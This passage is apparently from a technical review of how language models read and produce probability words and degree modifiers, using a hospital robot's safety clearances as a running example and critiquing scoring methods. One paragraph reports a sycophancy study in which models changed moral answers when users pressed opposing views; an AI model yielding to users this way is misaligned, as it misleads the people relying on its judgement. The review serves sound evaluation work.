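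Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones in the same family. GPT-4o-mini had an error of 12.81, compared with 7.05 for GPT-4o, and the 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had an error of 20.69, compared with 7.61 for the 26-billion-parameter version. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an error of 15.02, was the only model used in Tabach's experiment with degree modifiers. Larger models might have separated "slightly" from "somewhat" more reliably in that experiment, though the two tasks differ.

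The round trip can't show whether a model uses risk words the way people do. A model that always described a 20% risk as "likely" and always read "likely" as 20% would have no round-trip error, but a nurse reading its warnings would greatly overestimate the risk.

The same method works for distances if the tester sets a range. The tester could give the model a clearance, ask how crowded a corridor would justify it, and then ask for a clearance from that description. For clearances from 0.2 m to 1.4 m, the range is 1.2 m wide, so a model that always answers 0.8 m has an average error of 1.2/4 = 0.3 m. A model that returns only three well-spaced clearances has an average error of at least 0.1 m.

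### Probability words in sentences

Because people rarely use "likely" on its own, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; later published in *npj Complexity*) placed 17 phrases in short statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked models for the probability of the event. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama models and ERNIE-4, which was trained mainly on Chinese text. It ran all the models at temperature zero and compared their answers with an existing survey of 123 people.

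In the preprint, GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. According to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the journal version gives 13 phrases with significant differences. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It was 10 points away for "probable" and "unlikely", and 15 points higher for "likely", at about four-fifths compared with people's two-thirds. GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than the more capable GPT-4.

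Tang and colleagues also compared the whole spread of answers. They sorted the answers into 20 bins, each 5 points wide, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over bins of P × ln(P/Q)

P and Q are the shares of each group's answers that fall in a given bin. The divergence is zero when the two groups have the same share in every bin. Suppose people's answers are split evenly between the 65–70 and 70–75 bins, while a model puts a quarter of its answers in the lower bin and three-quarters in the upper one. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75), or about 0.14.

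This measure captures disagreement that an average misses, but it ignores how far apart the bins are. A model that answers 72% where people say 68% can score as badly as one that answers 20%. The formula also gives infinity if people use a bin that the model never uses. With one answer for each of 15 statements, a model leaves at least five of the 20 bins empty, so the result can depend on how the researchers handle empty bins. ERNIE-4's divergence from people was low for 16 of the 17 phrases, yet a test more sensitive to shifts in the typical answer found significant differences for 12.

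Tang and colleagues used temperature zero and varied the statement, so the spread in their results mostly reflects differences between statements, not between repeated runs. Answers varied less when the statements began with "he" or "she", and for several phrases they were all the same value. According to Ballon, the researchers attribute this to formulaic sentences about men and women in the training data. A simpler explanation may be that these statements covered a narrower range of topics, which could narrow the answers whatever the pronoun. The "he" and "she" statements all described everyday habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the others ranged from a military airfield to a charity gala.

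Changing the language had a larger effect. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40. The second difference may be a translation problem, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

### From data to words

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They gave it 20 numbers, such as heights, and asked it to choose the phrase that best described the chance that the next one would fall in a certain interval. They scored the answers in four ways.

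- **Pair-wise consistency:** opposite intervals, such as "below 99" and "above 99", get opposite phrases.
- **Monotonicity consistency:** the phrase never moves in the wrong direction as the interval widens or narrows.
- **Empirical consistency:** the phrase fits the data. If 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, the share is 60%, which falls within the range of 41% to 61% that the researchers assigned to "maybe".
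- **Empirical monotonicity consistency:** between two neighbouring intervals, the phrase goes up, goes down or stays the same exactly when the correct phrase does.

A model that always answers "maybe" gets a perfect score on the first two measures. GPT-4 had nearly perfect monotonicity partly because it often gave the same answer to a whole series of questions. Its score fell steeply on the fourth measure, which penalises repeated answers. GPT-4 still did better than random choice on all four measures. Asking it to calculate the probability before answering significantly improved only empirical consistency.

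### Words a model chooses for itself

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, had models answer quiz questions using phrases of uncertainty. It scored each phrase by how often the answers containing it were correct, rather than by asking models what the phrase means. If "likely" was the only such phrase a model used in 100 answers and 60 were right, "likely" would score about 0.60. When an answer contained several phrases, the method averaged their scores.

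For GPT-4o on science questions, the results look alarming.

| Phrase | GPT-4o's score | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The 11 published scores were probably rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the score of 0 for "likely" probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. The lowest score is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and all the others are multiples of 1/31. Rescaling would produce this pattern if the original scores had two decimal places and a range of 0.31. If they ran from 0.60 to 0.91, for example, "very likely" would originally have scored 0.71. If the scores were rescaled, the table gives the order and relative spacing of the phrases but not their probabilities.

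The method also pulls the scores of similarly spelled phrases together, so that rare phrases don't get extreme scores by chance. It measures similarity by comparing strings of three units. If the units are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of the six strings they contain between them, so the method treats these opposites as similar. The adjustment is small, but it could matter for a rarely used phrase.

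GPT-4o's answers with "I think" scored higher than those with "almost certain", the reverse of what people would expect. The researchers also tested how well the phrases separated correct answers from wrong ones, a test on which guessing would score 0.5. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 0.41 with the human values and about 0.6 with the fitted values. A person who took GPT-4o's phrases at face value would therefore have been slightly misled about which answers to trust.

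Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether a model uses a phrase consistently by its own standard, even if that use is not correct. They measured the model's confidence by asking a question repeatedly and checking how often the other answers contradicted the first. If 9 of 10 further answers agree with a statement marked "probably", the confidence for that "probably" is 0.9. They averaged this figure for each phrase, in 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

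A phrase's average confidence often failed to carry over from one set of questions to another. For GPT-5, the average from one set predicted the confidence behind new answers with an error of 0.11 in that set and 0.26 in other sets. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, with errors of 0.11 and 0.13. The order of the phrases appeared more stable across sets, largely because the researchers counted "no hedge at all" as a phrase. When they removed it, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, because the model clearly distinguished hedged statements from unhedged ones but was much less clear in distinguishing one hedge from another.

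### Where the studies conflict

Petridis and colleagues conclude that models closely match the values people assign to phrases, while Tang and colleagues emphasise that models differ from people on most phrases. These conclusions are compatible because a statistical test can detect an average shift of 5 points, even though it looks small on a graph from 0 to 100. Both studies found that models and people agree closely at the ends of the scale and at 50%, and that models place "likely" higher than people do.

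The differences in size could come from the models or the prompts. Petridis and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4, and their prompt asked about an isolated word. Tang and colleagues asked "with what probability do you think" the event would happen, which encourages the model to add its own beliefs about the event. Belém, Kelly and colleagues tried to separate out such beliefs in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. The topic may matter too. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. Their earlier preprint, *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), reports that GPT-4 gave different probabilities in the two settings for "not certain" and for "low risk", the more worrying of the two for a robot.

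The conflict with the ICML study is sharper because that study places "likely" far below the human value. Differences between models can't fully explain this, since both that study and the one by Petridis and colleagues included GPT-4o. The difference in tasks is a more likely cause. A model can rate "likely" at about 70% and still use the word mainly for questions it gets wrong. The scores were also probably rescaled, which would exaggerate the difference.

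Even smaller changes in method can affect this kind of result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which mainly tested open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept the answer fixed and changed only the context in which it measured the model's internal score for that answer. This changed the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal score by an amount about as large as the gap itself.

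The listening tests by Petridis and by Tang apply when a robot is told that "a bump is likely". The ICML study and the work of Liu and Cohan apply when the robot tells a nurse that the corridor is "likely" to be clear.

### Rewording the request

Petridis and colleagues used one wording for each test, so part of the bias they found could come from that wording. Most of the evidence on rewording comes from other tasks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed questions without changing their correct answers. For each type of change, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

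| Model | Drop after paraphrasing (points) | Drop after typos and other word-level changes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the language more standard, which could explain the small effect on the other models. Typos and spacing errors did more damage, and a nurse typing in a hurry will make them. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, so results on one wording are a poor basis for choosing a robot's model.

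These figures are limited evidence about safety margins. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the variation could be chance. Accuracy also can't show gradual changes, since a robot's clearance could move from 0.5 m to 0.6 m without any answer becoming "wrong". *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) is closer to what a margin test needs because it asks for the same number in three paraphrases and compares the answers.

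*JudgeSense* (2026) separated the effect of rewording a prompt from chance variation in 25 models that grade other models' work. It compared how often each model's verdicts agreed after a rewording with how often they agreed when the identical prompt was repeated. If a model's verdicts match 90% of the time on repeats and 84% of the time after rewording, the rewording accounts for 6 of the 16 points of disagreement. By this measure, rewording reduced agreement in almost every combination of model and task.

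Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices after rewording 262 prompts about which of two problems to deal with first. In their number-to-word test, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues drew each scenario's instructions at random from ten wordings. GPT-5.4 still chose one phrase for each level of likelihood, so the wording apparently made no difference. In both studies the models chose from a short list, and such choices may be more stable than a freely chosen distance in metres.

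Testers must also decide which rewordings are harmless. Romanou and colleagues could check that the correct answer stayed the same, but "the corridor is crowded" has no single correct clearance. A paraphrasing program might replace "crowded" with "packed", and a larger clearance would then be right. The risk word should therefore stay fixed while the rest of the sentence changes, and people should confirm that the new version describes an equally dangerous situation. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* took a similar precaution by discarding any rewording that either of two judges rejected.

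### When the model listens and when it speaks

An upward bias in the model's probability estimates can make a robot more or less cautious, depending on who is speaking and what the word describes. Suppose a nurse says a bump is "unlikely," meaning 20%, but the model interprets the word as 30%. In the hospital example with a patient at risk, this raises the best clearance from 0.7 m to 0.8 m, which is slightly more cautious than the nurse intended.

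Now suppose the robot's estimate is 30%, and it tells the nurse that a bump is "unlikely". The nurse takes this to mean 20%. At the starting clearance of 0.2 m, the expected harm is equivalent to 90 units of delay, but the nurse thinks it is 60 and may decide not to move the patient. Petridis and colleagues warn that a model can give this kind of false reassurance when it calls side effects "unlikely" or a fault "improbable".

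An upward bias has the opposite effect when the word describes a safe outcome, because it makes the model less careful. If a nurse says that a patient is "likely" to stay seated and means 70%, a model that interprets the word as 85% estimates the chance that the patient will stand up at 15% instead of 30%. The clearance that looks best then falls from 0.8 m to 0.7 m. Testers should measure the bias separately for words about harm and words about safety.

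The warning about false reassurance also assumes that models match phrases to probabilities the same way when writing as when reading, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the number-to-word test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, all nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood by expert standards, which would tend to make a person too worried about a hazard rather than too relaxed. The average overstatement was only about 1 percentage point for GPT-5.4, but most of the other models, many of them small, made much larger errors.

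The round trip can't yet settle the question. The models' upward shift as listeners averaged between 1.4 and 5.4 points per word for the three pairs of ordinary antonyms, and even GPT-5.5 had a round-trip error of 4.49. Petridis and colleagues reported the size of that error but not its direction. If testers recorded the direction, they could see whether a model that starts with a 30% risk tends to get back more or less than 30%. They would also need people to read the model's words, since false reassurance depends on the number a person infers from them.

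## Testing whether stronger words bring more caution

A tester checks monotonicity by comparing the model's numbers for every pair of words on the ladder. Suppose the hospital robot travels at a fixed speed in a corridor wide enough for any clearance the model might choose, and the model gives these invented answers:

| Word | "Empty" | "Quiet" | "Busy" | "Crowded" | "Packed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
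| Clearance (m) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The five words form 10 pairs, and in eight of them the stronger word gets more clearance. "Quiet" and "busy" get the same clearance. The two strongest words, "crowded" and "packed", are reversed, so the robot leaves people 10 cm less room in a packed corridor than in a crowded one.

### Scoring a whole ladder

The share of pairs in the right order depends on how the tester counts ties.

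| Ties count as | The model above | A model that always answers 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Half a success | 8.5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Failures | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first row follows the definition of monotonicity, which counts ties as successes, so the model that gives the same margin for every word scores highest. *IDEA* (2026) also counts ties as successes in the 87.6% ordinal consistency it reports for verbal probabilities in a decision framework.

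Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation instead. It replaces each number with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The words have ranks 1 to 5, and the clearances have ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 4, with tied values sharing their average rank. The correlation is about 0.87, which may seem close to perfect.

The correlation doesn't depend on the size of a reversal or where on the ladder it occurs. "Packed" would get 0.8 m less than "crowded" if the model gave "crowded" 1.5 m, but only a harmless centimetre less if it gave "crowded" 0.71 m. The ranks would stay the same in both cases, so the correlation would still be 0.87. When five clearances all differ and one neighbouring pair is swapped, the correlation is 0.9, whether the pair is "empty" and "quiet" or "crowded" and "packed".

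Testers should therefore also report the largest reversal in physical units, along with the two words involved. Here it is 0.10 m, between "crowded" and "packed". At 0.8 m/s the robot covers that distance in an eighth of a second, which is half its reaction time. An engineer can use that comparison to judge whether the reversal matters, but can't judge this from a correlation of 0.87.

### A reversal in newtons

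In a real example, *Tabero* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI model to pick up groceries with a simulated robot arm. The model sets the arm's movements and grip force from camera images, touch readings and an instruction. The training instructions contained "firmly" or "tightly" for recordings at the gripper's full force setting, and "gently" or "softly" for recordings at a tenth of that setting. The paper then tested two adverbs that were not used in training, "lightly" and "forcefully". The table shows the average grip force in newtons for three versions of the model, which differ in the kind of touch information they receive.

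| Touch information | "Gently", "softly" | "Lightly" | "Forcefully" | "Firmly", "tightly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of markers on the fingertips | 3.7 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| Measured forces | 3.3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| Images of the contact | 3.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 30.6 |

Wu and colleagues describe the forces for the new adverbs as intermediate and in line with their meanings. But most people would probably take "forcefully" to be at least as strong as "firmly", and every version assigns it less force. The gap is 14.3 N in the first version and 17.5 N and 18.8 N in the others. If "forcefully" should rank above "firmly", the rank correlation is 0.8 in each version.

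"Lightly" is the more worrying word when the robot handles something breakable, because it produced about three to four times the force of "gently" and only 1.2 to 3.6 N less than "forcefully". The model had learned grip force from four adverbs, so a general language model that writes down a number may not have this weakness. Lower force was also associated with more failures, as the first version completed 52% of its tasks with the gentle adverbs and 86% with the firm ones.

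A test with only two words can be useful if the tester swaps them. *TempoBridge* (2026) instructed a real robot arm to do the first part of a task "quickly" and the second "slowly", then swapped the words. This made it possible to separate the effect of the wording from the natural speed of each movement. An existing robot model, π0.5, changed its speed only slightly and inconsistently. With the researchers' method added, the median speed was higher for "quickly" than for "slowly" in all three tasks.

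### Reversals that arise by chance

A model's answers vary between runs and rewordings, so some reversals happen by chance. Suppose each word's average clearance has a standard error of 0.03 m, and the errors are independent. The difference between two words then has a standard error of about 0.042 m, and a reversal of 0.10 m is more than twice that. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a pair chosen in advance, because the tester has picked the largest reversal out of ten pairs. Even a model that gives every word the same clearance would typically show a largest reversal of 0.05 or 0.06 m. The safest check is to run the suspicious pair again with new rewordings.

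Conversely, the averages can be in the right order even when many single runs are not. If "crowded" averages 0.80 m and "packed" 0.90 m, and single answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, a robot told "packed" will keep less clearance than one told "crowded" about 32% of the time.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, correct for chance directly. They gave nine models three simulated dilemmas and made one fact in each more serious over five levels. In one dilemma, a chemical leak grew from a contained breach to one that poisoned a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. At each level they recorded how often the model took a particular action. Their measure divides the net change from the first level to the last by the total movement along the way. For the crowding ladder, the net change is 0.4 m and the total movement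 is 0.6 m, so the measure is 0.67.

Before dividing, they subtract the back-and-forth movement expected from chance. With 500 runs per level, if a model acted half the time at every level, chance would add about 7.6 percentage points. After this correction, only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9. In one of the reversals, which came at the top of the scale as with "packed", GPT-5.4 recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer less and less often as the price rose through the first four levels, then more often at the fifth.

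Testing safety margins would require a stricter version of this measure. Libert and colleagues accept movement in either direction, because their dilemmas have no correct answer, and they give the full score of 1 to a response that doesn't change. Under these rules, a robot that steadily reduced its clearance as the corridor filled up would also score 1.

In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) also used ladders of severity, but with models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They scored four ladders, each with five increasingly serious customer complaints, by the expected severity level, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. This score can separate cases that share the same top answer. If a model puts 90% on level 2 and 10% on level 3, the expected level is 2.1. With 60% and 40%, it is 2.4, though level 2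 is still the top answer.

The commercial model in that study, Jev, kept every ladder in order. The smallest of the three Kev models, which are open, and both versions of Laya, another open model, kept only about half in order. They also compressed the scale, rating cosmetic complaints too high and the most severe ones too low. A robot with the same bias would be too cautious in an empty corridor and not cautious enough in a packed one.

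Both studies varied the facts of a case, and a model that responds correctly to worse facts may still respond badly to stronger words.

### Ten degree modifiers

Tabach's experiment is the most detailed test of how a model acts on a graded series of words. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled how a job role divided its time among three tasks, and it could change the division only by sending numbers through a tool. Tabach ran the whole experiment at temperature 0 and again at 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs. At each temperature, 300 runs didn't mention the current division, 3,000 stated a starting share for the task, and 10 were checks with exact numbers.

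Without a stated starting share, the ten modifiers produced five median values at temperature zero: 45%, 50%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The rank correlation between word strength and the number was 0.845, almost the same as for the invented crowding ladder. Despite this correlation, the order was again partly reversed, as "moderately more time" produced 45%, five points below "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". Tabach suggests that the model may have treated "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate. A robot that made the same mistake would add less distance for "moderately more" than for "slightly more".

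Raising the temperature didn't restore the lost distinctions. The number of different medians rose only from five to six, the correlation was 0.834, and "moderately" still ranked below several weaker words. Of the prompts that stated a starting share, 69% produced more than one value, up from 24%, so the extra randomness mostly made single answers less predictable.

Tabach had no human answers for comparison, but a survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics covers four of the ten words. In *Evaluating Qualifiers in Rating Scales*, Earp, Fox and Kaplan (2019) asked 355 people recruited online to rate "how much" each term meant on a scale from 0 to 100.

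| Word | People's median rating | Claude Haiku 4.5's median share of time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 18 | 50 |
| Mildly | 31 | 50 |
| Somewhat | 42 | 50 |
| Moderately | 51.5 | 45 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order and the gaps are comparable. People separated each word from the next by roughly 10 points, while the model gave three words the same value and the strongest word the lowest. However, people rated dozens of terms one after another, which encourages raters to spread the words out, while the model saw one word per conversation. Earp and colleagues concluded that the value of a word may depend on the other options available. A fair comparison would give each person a single word and the same task as the model.

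Stronger wording also has irregular effects in other tasks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers to moral questions when a user stated an opposing opinion with increasing confidence. In four of the nine models that reacted to the opinion, the effect didn't increase with the user's confidence, though only three of these results survived a correction for multiple tests. GPT-5-mini reacted most to the middle level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted less at each higher level. A model may be right to resist a confident user, whereas a smaller clearance for "packed" would be an error. Still, these results show that testers can't assume stronger wording will produce a larger response.

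### How the starting value changes the ladder

In the other 3,000 runs of each round, the prompt gave a current share from 0% to 89% and included an instruction such as "slightly increase" it. Tabach measured how well the word and the starting share each explained the result. The method ranks all the outputs from lowest to highest, groups them by word or by starting share, and calculates how much of the variation in rank lies between the groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting share scored 0.782 and the word 0.079.

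This tenfold difference exaggerates the problem because the output was the new share rather than the size of the change. If a model always added 1 point for the weakest word, 2 for the next and 10 for the strongest, each word would have a fixed meaning, but with Tabach's ten starting shares, the starting share would still account for about 99% of the ordinary variance in the new share. The result also depends on which starting shares the tester includes. For starting shares up to 25%, the word explained 65.3% of the variation and the starting share 12.5%. For those from 32% to 75%, the word explained 6.5% and the starting share 88.0%. Tabach chose this split after looking at the results, and the second group covers a wider range, which favours the starting share as an explanation.

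The shrinking gap between weak and strong words is better evidence. At starting shares of 0% and 5%, the strong words produced medians about 40 points higher than the weak ones. At 50% the gap was 5 points. At 75% all ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced the same median of 80%, even though the model chose values above 90% in other runs. The rank correlation fell from above 0.91 at the lowest starting shares to about zero at 75%.

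Some shrinkage can be justified when little room is left, but testers need to know that it happens. A ladder might look well ordered when it starts from a clearance of 0.2 m but show no response to the words when it starts from 1.0 m. Testers should run the ladder from at least a low, a middle and a high starting margin and report each result separately.

### Near the limit

When the starting share was 89%, the strength of the word determined whether the model acted. The table shows the results at temperature zero, with 30 runs for each word.

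| Word | Runs without any action | Result when the model acted |
|---|---|---|
| The five weakest, up to "moderately" | 0 for each word | A small increase |
| "Considerably", "substantially", "significantly" | 30 for each word | – |
| "Dramatically" | 29 | One action in 30 runs |
| "Drastically" | 2 | A median of 91.2%, near the highest possible |

In the runs without an action, the model wrote a reply instead, typically pointing out that the three shares had to add up to 100%. Someone at a screen could read this and rephrase the request, but a delivery robot with no screen would keep its old settings. If its clearance were 1.30 m and the maximum 1.50 m, "slightly more distance" might raise the clearance to 1.35 m while "considerably more distance" left it at 1.30 m.

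To catch such a reversal, testers should count the missing calls and record the margin the machine would keep, which in these runs is the old one.

"Dramatically" and "drastically" are close in meaning, and both had a median of 70% when no starting share was given. Tabach suggests that they differed at a starting share of 89% because "drastically" works like "as much as possible", a request the model can still fulfil when little room remains. This is a guess, and each word appeared in only one sentence, so another phrasing might give a different pattern.

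The study tested one small model on one office task, and stronger models have come out since. It tested only requests for an increase, but being more cautious about speed or force usually means lowering it. The study also had no prompt without a modifier, so it can't show whether the four weakest words had any effect. If they had none, "moderately" made the requested increase smaller.

### From known probabilities to words

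A robot that reports risks to a nurse must also use stronger words for higher risks. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this with 100 known probability distributions, each standing for the output of a forecasting system. The distributions combined ten peaks, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of concentration, from 50 to 950, where a higher level means a narrower spread. The model saw 100 numbers drawn from a distribution, then picked one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven certainty phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

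The researchers repeated this ten times at each of ten temperatures in six settings, including floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations, for a total of 60,000 answers per model. They measured consistency by how often repeated runs gave the same phrase.

The formula for their calibration score, which mainly measures order, is:

score = share of pairs in order × log(phrases used) ÷ log(phrases offered)

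The test includes every pair of answers in which the model chose different phrases. A pair counts 1 if the stronger phrase goes with the higher number, 0.5 if the numbers are equal, and 0 if it goes with the lower number. The number is the peak for likelihood and the concentration for certainty.

A model can be perfectly consistent and still get the order wrong. In an invented example, a model always describes risks of 20%, 50% and 80% as "unlikely", "likely" and "unlikely", so a nurse would hear the same reassuring word for a 20% risk and an 80% risk. Its "likely" at 50% is correctly above its "unlikely" at 20% but wrongly above its "unlikely" at 80%, so half the pairs are in order. The model has used two of seven phrases, and log 2 ÷ log 7 is about 0.36, so its score is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18.

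The smallest DeepSeek model in the study, R1-7B, also scored 0.18 for likelihood, with a consistency of 0.96.

| Model | Likelihood: order | Likelihood: consistency | Certainty: order | Certainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
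| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Consistency is a poor guide to whether a model responds to stronger words with more caution. Gemma3-4B was far more consistent than Qwen3-32B on likelihood, but its order score was about a third as high.

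The low scores are hard to interpret because the formula lowers the score both for putting phrases in the wrong order and for using few of them. A model that used only two phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.36. A program that picked among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.5, which is higher than four of the models scored for likelihood and higher than any scored for certainty. Random choices bring in phrases that a model otherwise never uses, which also helps to explain why a higher temperature slightly improved the order scores of most models while making them less consistent. Reporting the two parts of the formula separately would remove the ambiguity.

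Another problem with the certainty scores is that the test distributions were all fairly narrow. Even the widest had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, with most of its numbers between roughly 41% and 69%. "Completely uncertain" would be an odd description of that forecast, but a model had to use the phrase somewhere to get a perfect score. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", which seems fairly sensible for these inputs.

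Concentration is also an imperfect measure of spread. A distribution with a peak of 5% and a concentration of 50 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while one with a peak of 55% and a concentration of 150 has a standard deviation of about 4.0 points. The scoring treats the second as more certain even though it is more spread out. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54, though GPT-5.4 still scored far below the 0.96 it reached for likelihood. Giving the models the exact peak and concentration didn't improve their scores, so they probably had trouble choosing the words, not reading the numbers.

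The best-supported finding is therefore that GPT-5.4 kept verbal probabilities in nearly perfect order. Six of the other models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest large models are more capable than any in the study.

### When a tie matters

A tie is harmless if people don't agree on which word is stronger, or if the shared margin is large enough for the stronger one. It can also be harmless if another setting changes, for instance if "quiet" and "busy" both get 0.5 m but the model lowers the speed for "busy".

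Ties do more harm when the speaker changes words to correct the robot. A nurse might say "busy", see the robot pass too close to a patient, and then say "crowded" to get a different margin. If both words give 0.5 m, the second message has no effect, and the nurse can't tell whether the robot misheard, refused or had already reached its limit. A useful measure is the number of word pairs that people reliably put in order but the model ties. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that count would include "slightly" and "somewhat" if people also kept them 24 points apart in Tabach's task.

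Two words can have the same median margin even when the model's answers to them differ. Suppose "quiet" yields 0.5 m in all 20 runs, while "busy" yields 0.5 m in 12 runs and 0.7 m in 8. Both medians are 0.5 m, but the averages are 0.50 m and 0.58 m. The model gives "busy" a larger margin in only some runs, so the problem is more that its answers vary than that it ranks the words wrongly.

Margins can also rise with every word on the ladder and still differ too little to be useful. If the five crowding words yield 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 m, the rank correlation is exactly 1, but the margins for "empty" and "packed" differ by only 4 cm, which few people in the corridor would notice. Testers should report the difference between the lowest and highest margins along with the largest reversal, and compare that difference with the range people give for the same words.

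## Separating the word from its context

A robot that used the same force on every "fragile" object would drop some and break others. With the two-fingered grip from the first section and the same friction, a 60 g egg needs about 0.6 N from each finger and a 10 kg television needs about 98 N, so the force should differ even though both objects are described as "fragile".

Other changes are harder to defend. Suppose a nurse says it's "possible" that a patient with a broken leg will stand up, and means about 40%. A model that assigns this a much lower probability might report that the nurse means 10%. The broken leg is a good reason to doubt the nurse's estimate, but the model's own estimate isn't evidence of what the nurse meant.

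The model should use its own knowledge to estimate how likely the event is and to choose the margin, but not to report what the speaker believes. If the nurse means 40% and the model's own estimate is 10%, a system that stores both numbers can flag the disagreement or use the higher one. If the system stores only a blend of 20%, it can do neither, because the nurse's estimate can't be recovered.

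### Choosing the relevant facts in advance

Almost any shift can be made to look sensible afterwards, so testers should list the facts that ought to change the margin before they see any answers. They then change one fact at a time and keep the risk word fixed. For the hospital robot in a "crowded" corridor, the list and some invented results might look like this:

| Change | Expected effect on speed limit | Measured change (m/s) |
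|---|---|---|
| Dry floor to wet floor | Lower, because braking takes longer | −0.15 |
| Porters to patients on crutches | Lower, because a collision would do more harm | −0.20 |
| One nurse's name to another's | None | −0.01 |
| Calm wording to anxious wording | None | −0.12 |

The model responds correctly to both relevant facts, but an anxious tone lowers the speed almost as much as a wet floor does. Testers should average the absolute sizes of the shifts caused by irrelevant facts, as they do for the gaps between the model's answers and people's, and compare the result with the chance variation between repeated runs.

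*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes the same odds as either an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". A robot test could similarly compare "a 90% chance of passing without contact" with "a 10% chance of contact". Both descriptions should produce the same clearance.

Testers should also decide beforehand how large a shift must be to matter. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, set this threshold at 5 percentage points before testing whether models give less weight to information that someone else reported. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reduction averaged 5.4 points, but the lower bound after correction for multiple tests was 3.8. Jhang therefore counted the effect as real but did not conclude that it exceeded the threshold.

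### When a model's belief changes the speaker's number

The main evidence that models mix up their own beliefs with a speaker's comes from Belém and colleagues, who tested ten models between April and June 2024. The models ranged from Gemma 2B to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and much stronger ones have come out since. The study covers only verbal probabilities.

Belém and colleagues combined 14 expressions, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", with 60 statements that no outsider could check. For a question such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", the task was to give the probability from Maria's point of view, as a multiple of 5 from 0 to 100. They first collected answers from 94 people, who saw each expression twice, and used the spread of these answers as the human standard.

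Each answer's score was the percentage of people's answers that matched it. If a model answered 70 for "probable" and 15% of people's answers were 70, it scored 15. Always choosing the most common human answer would score 27.6 on average, while individual people scored 17.6. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than individual people, with Gemini Pro at 25.4 and GPT-4 at 24.4, so most of the models interpreted the expressions well when they had no prior information about whether the statement was true.

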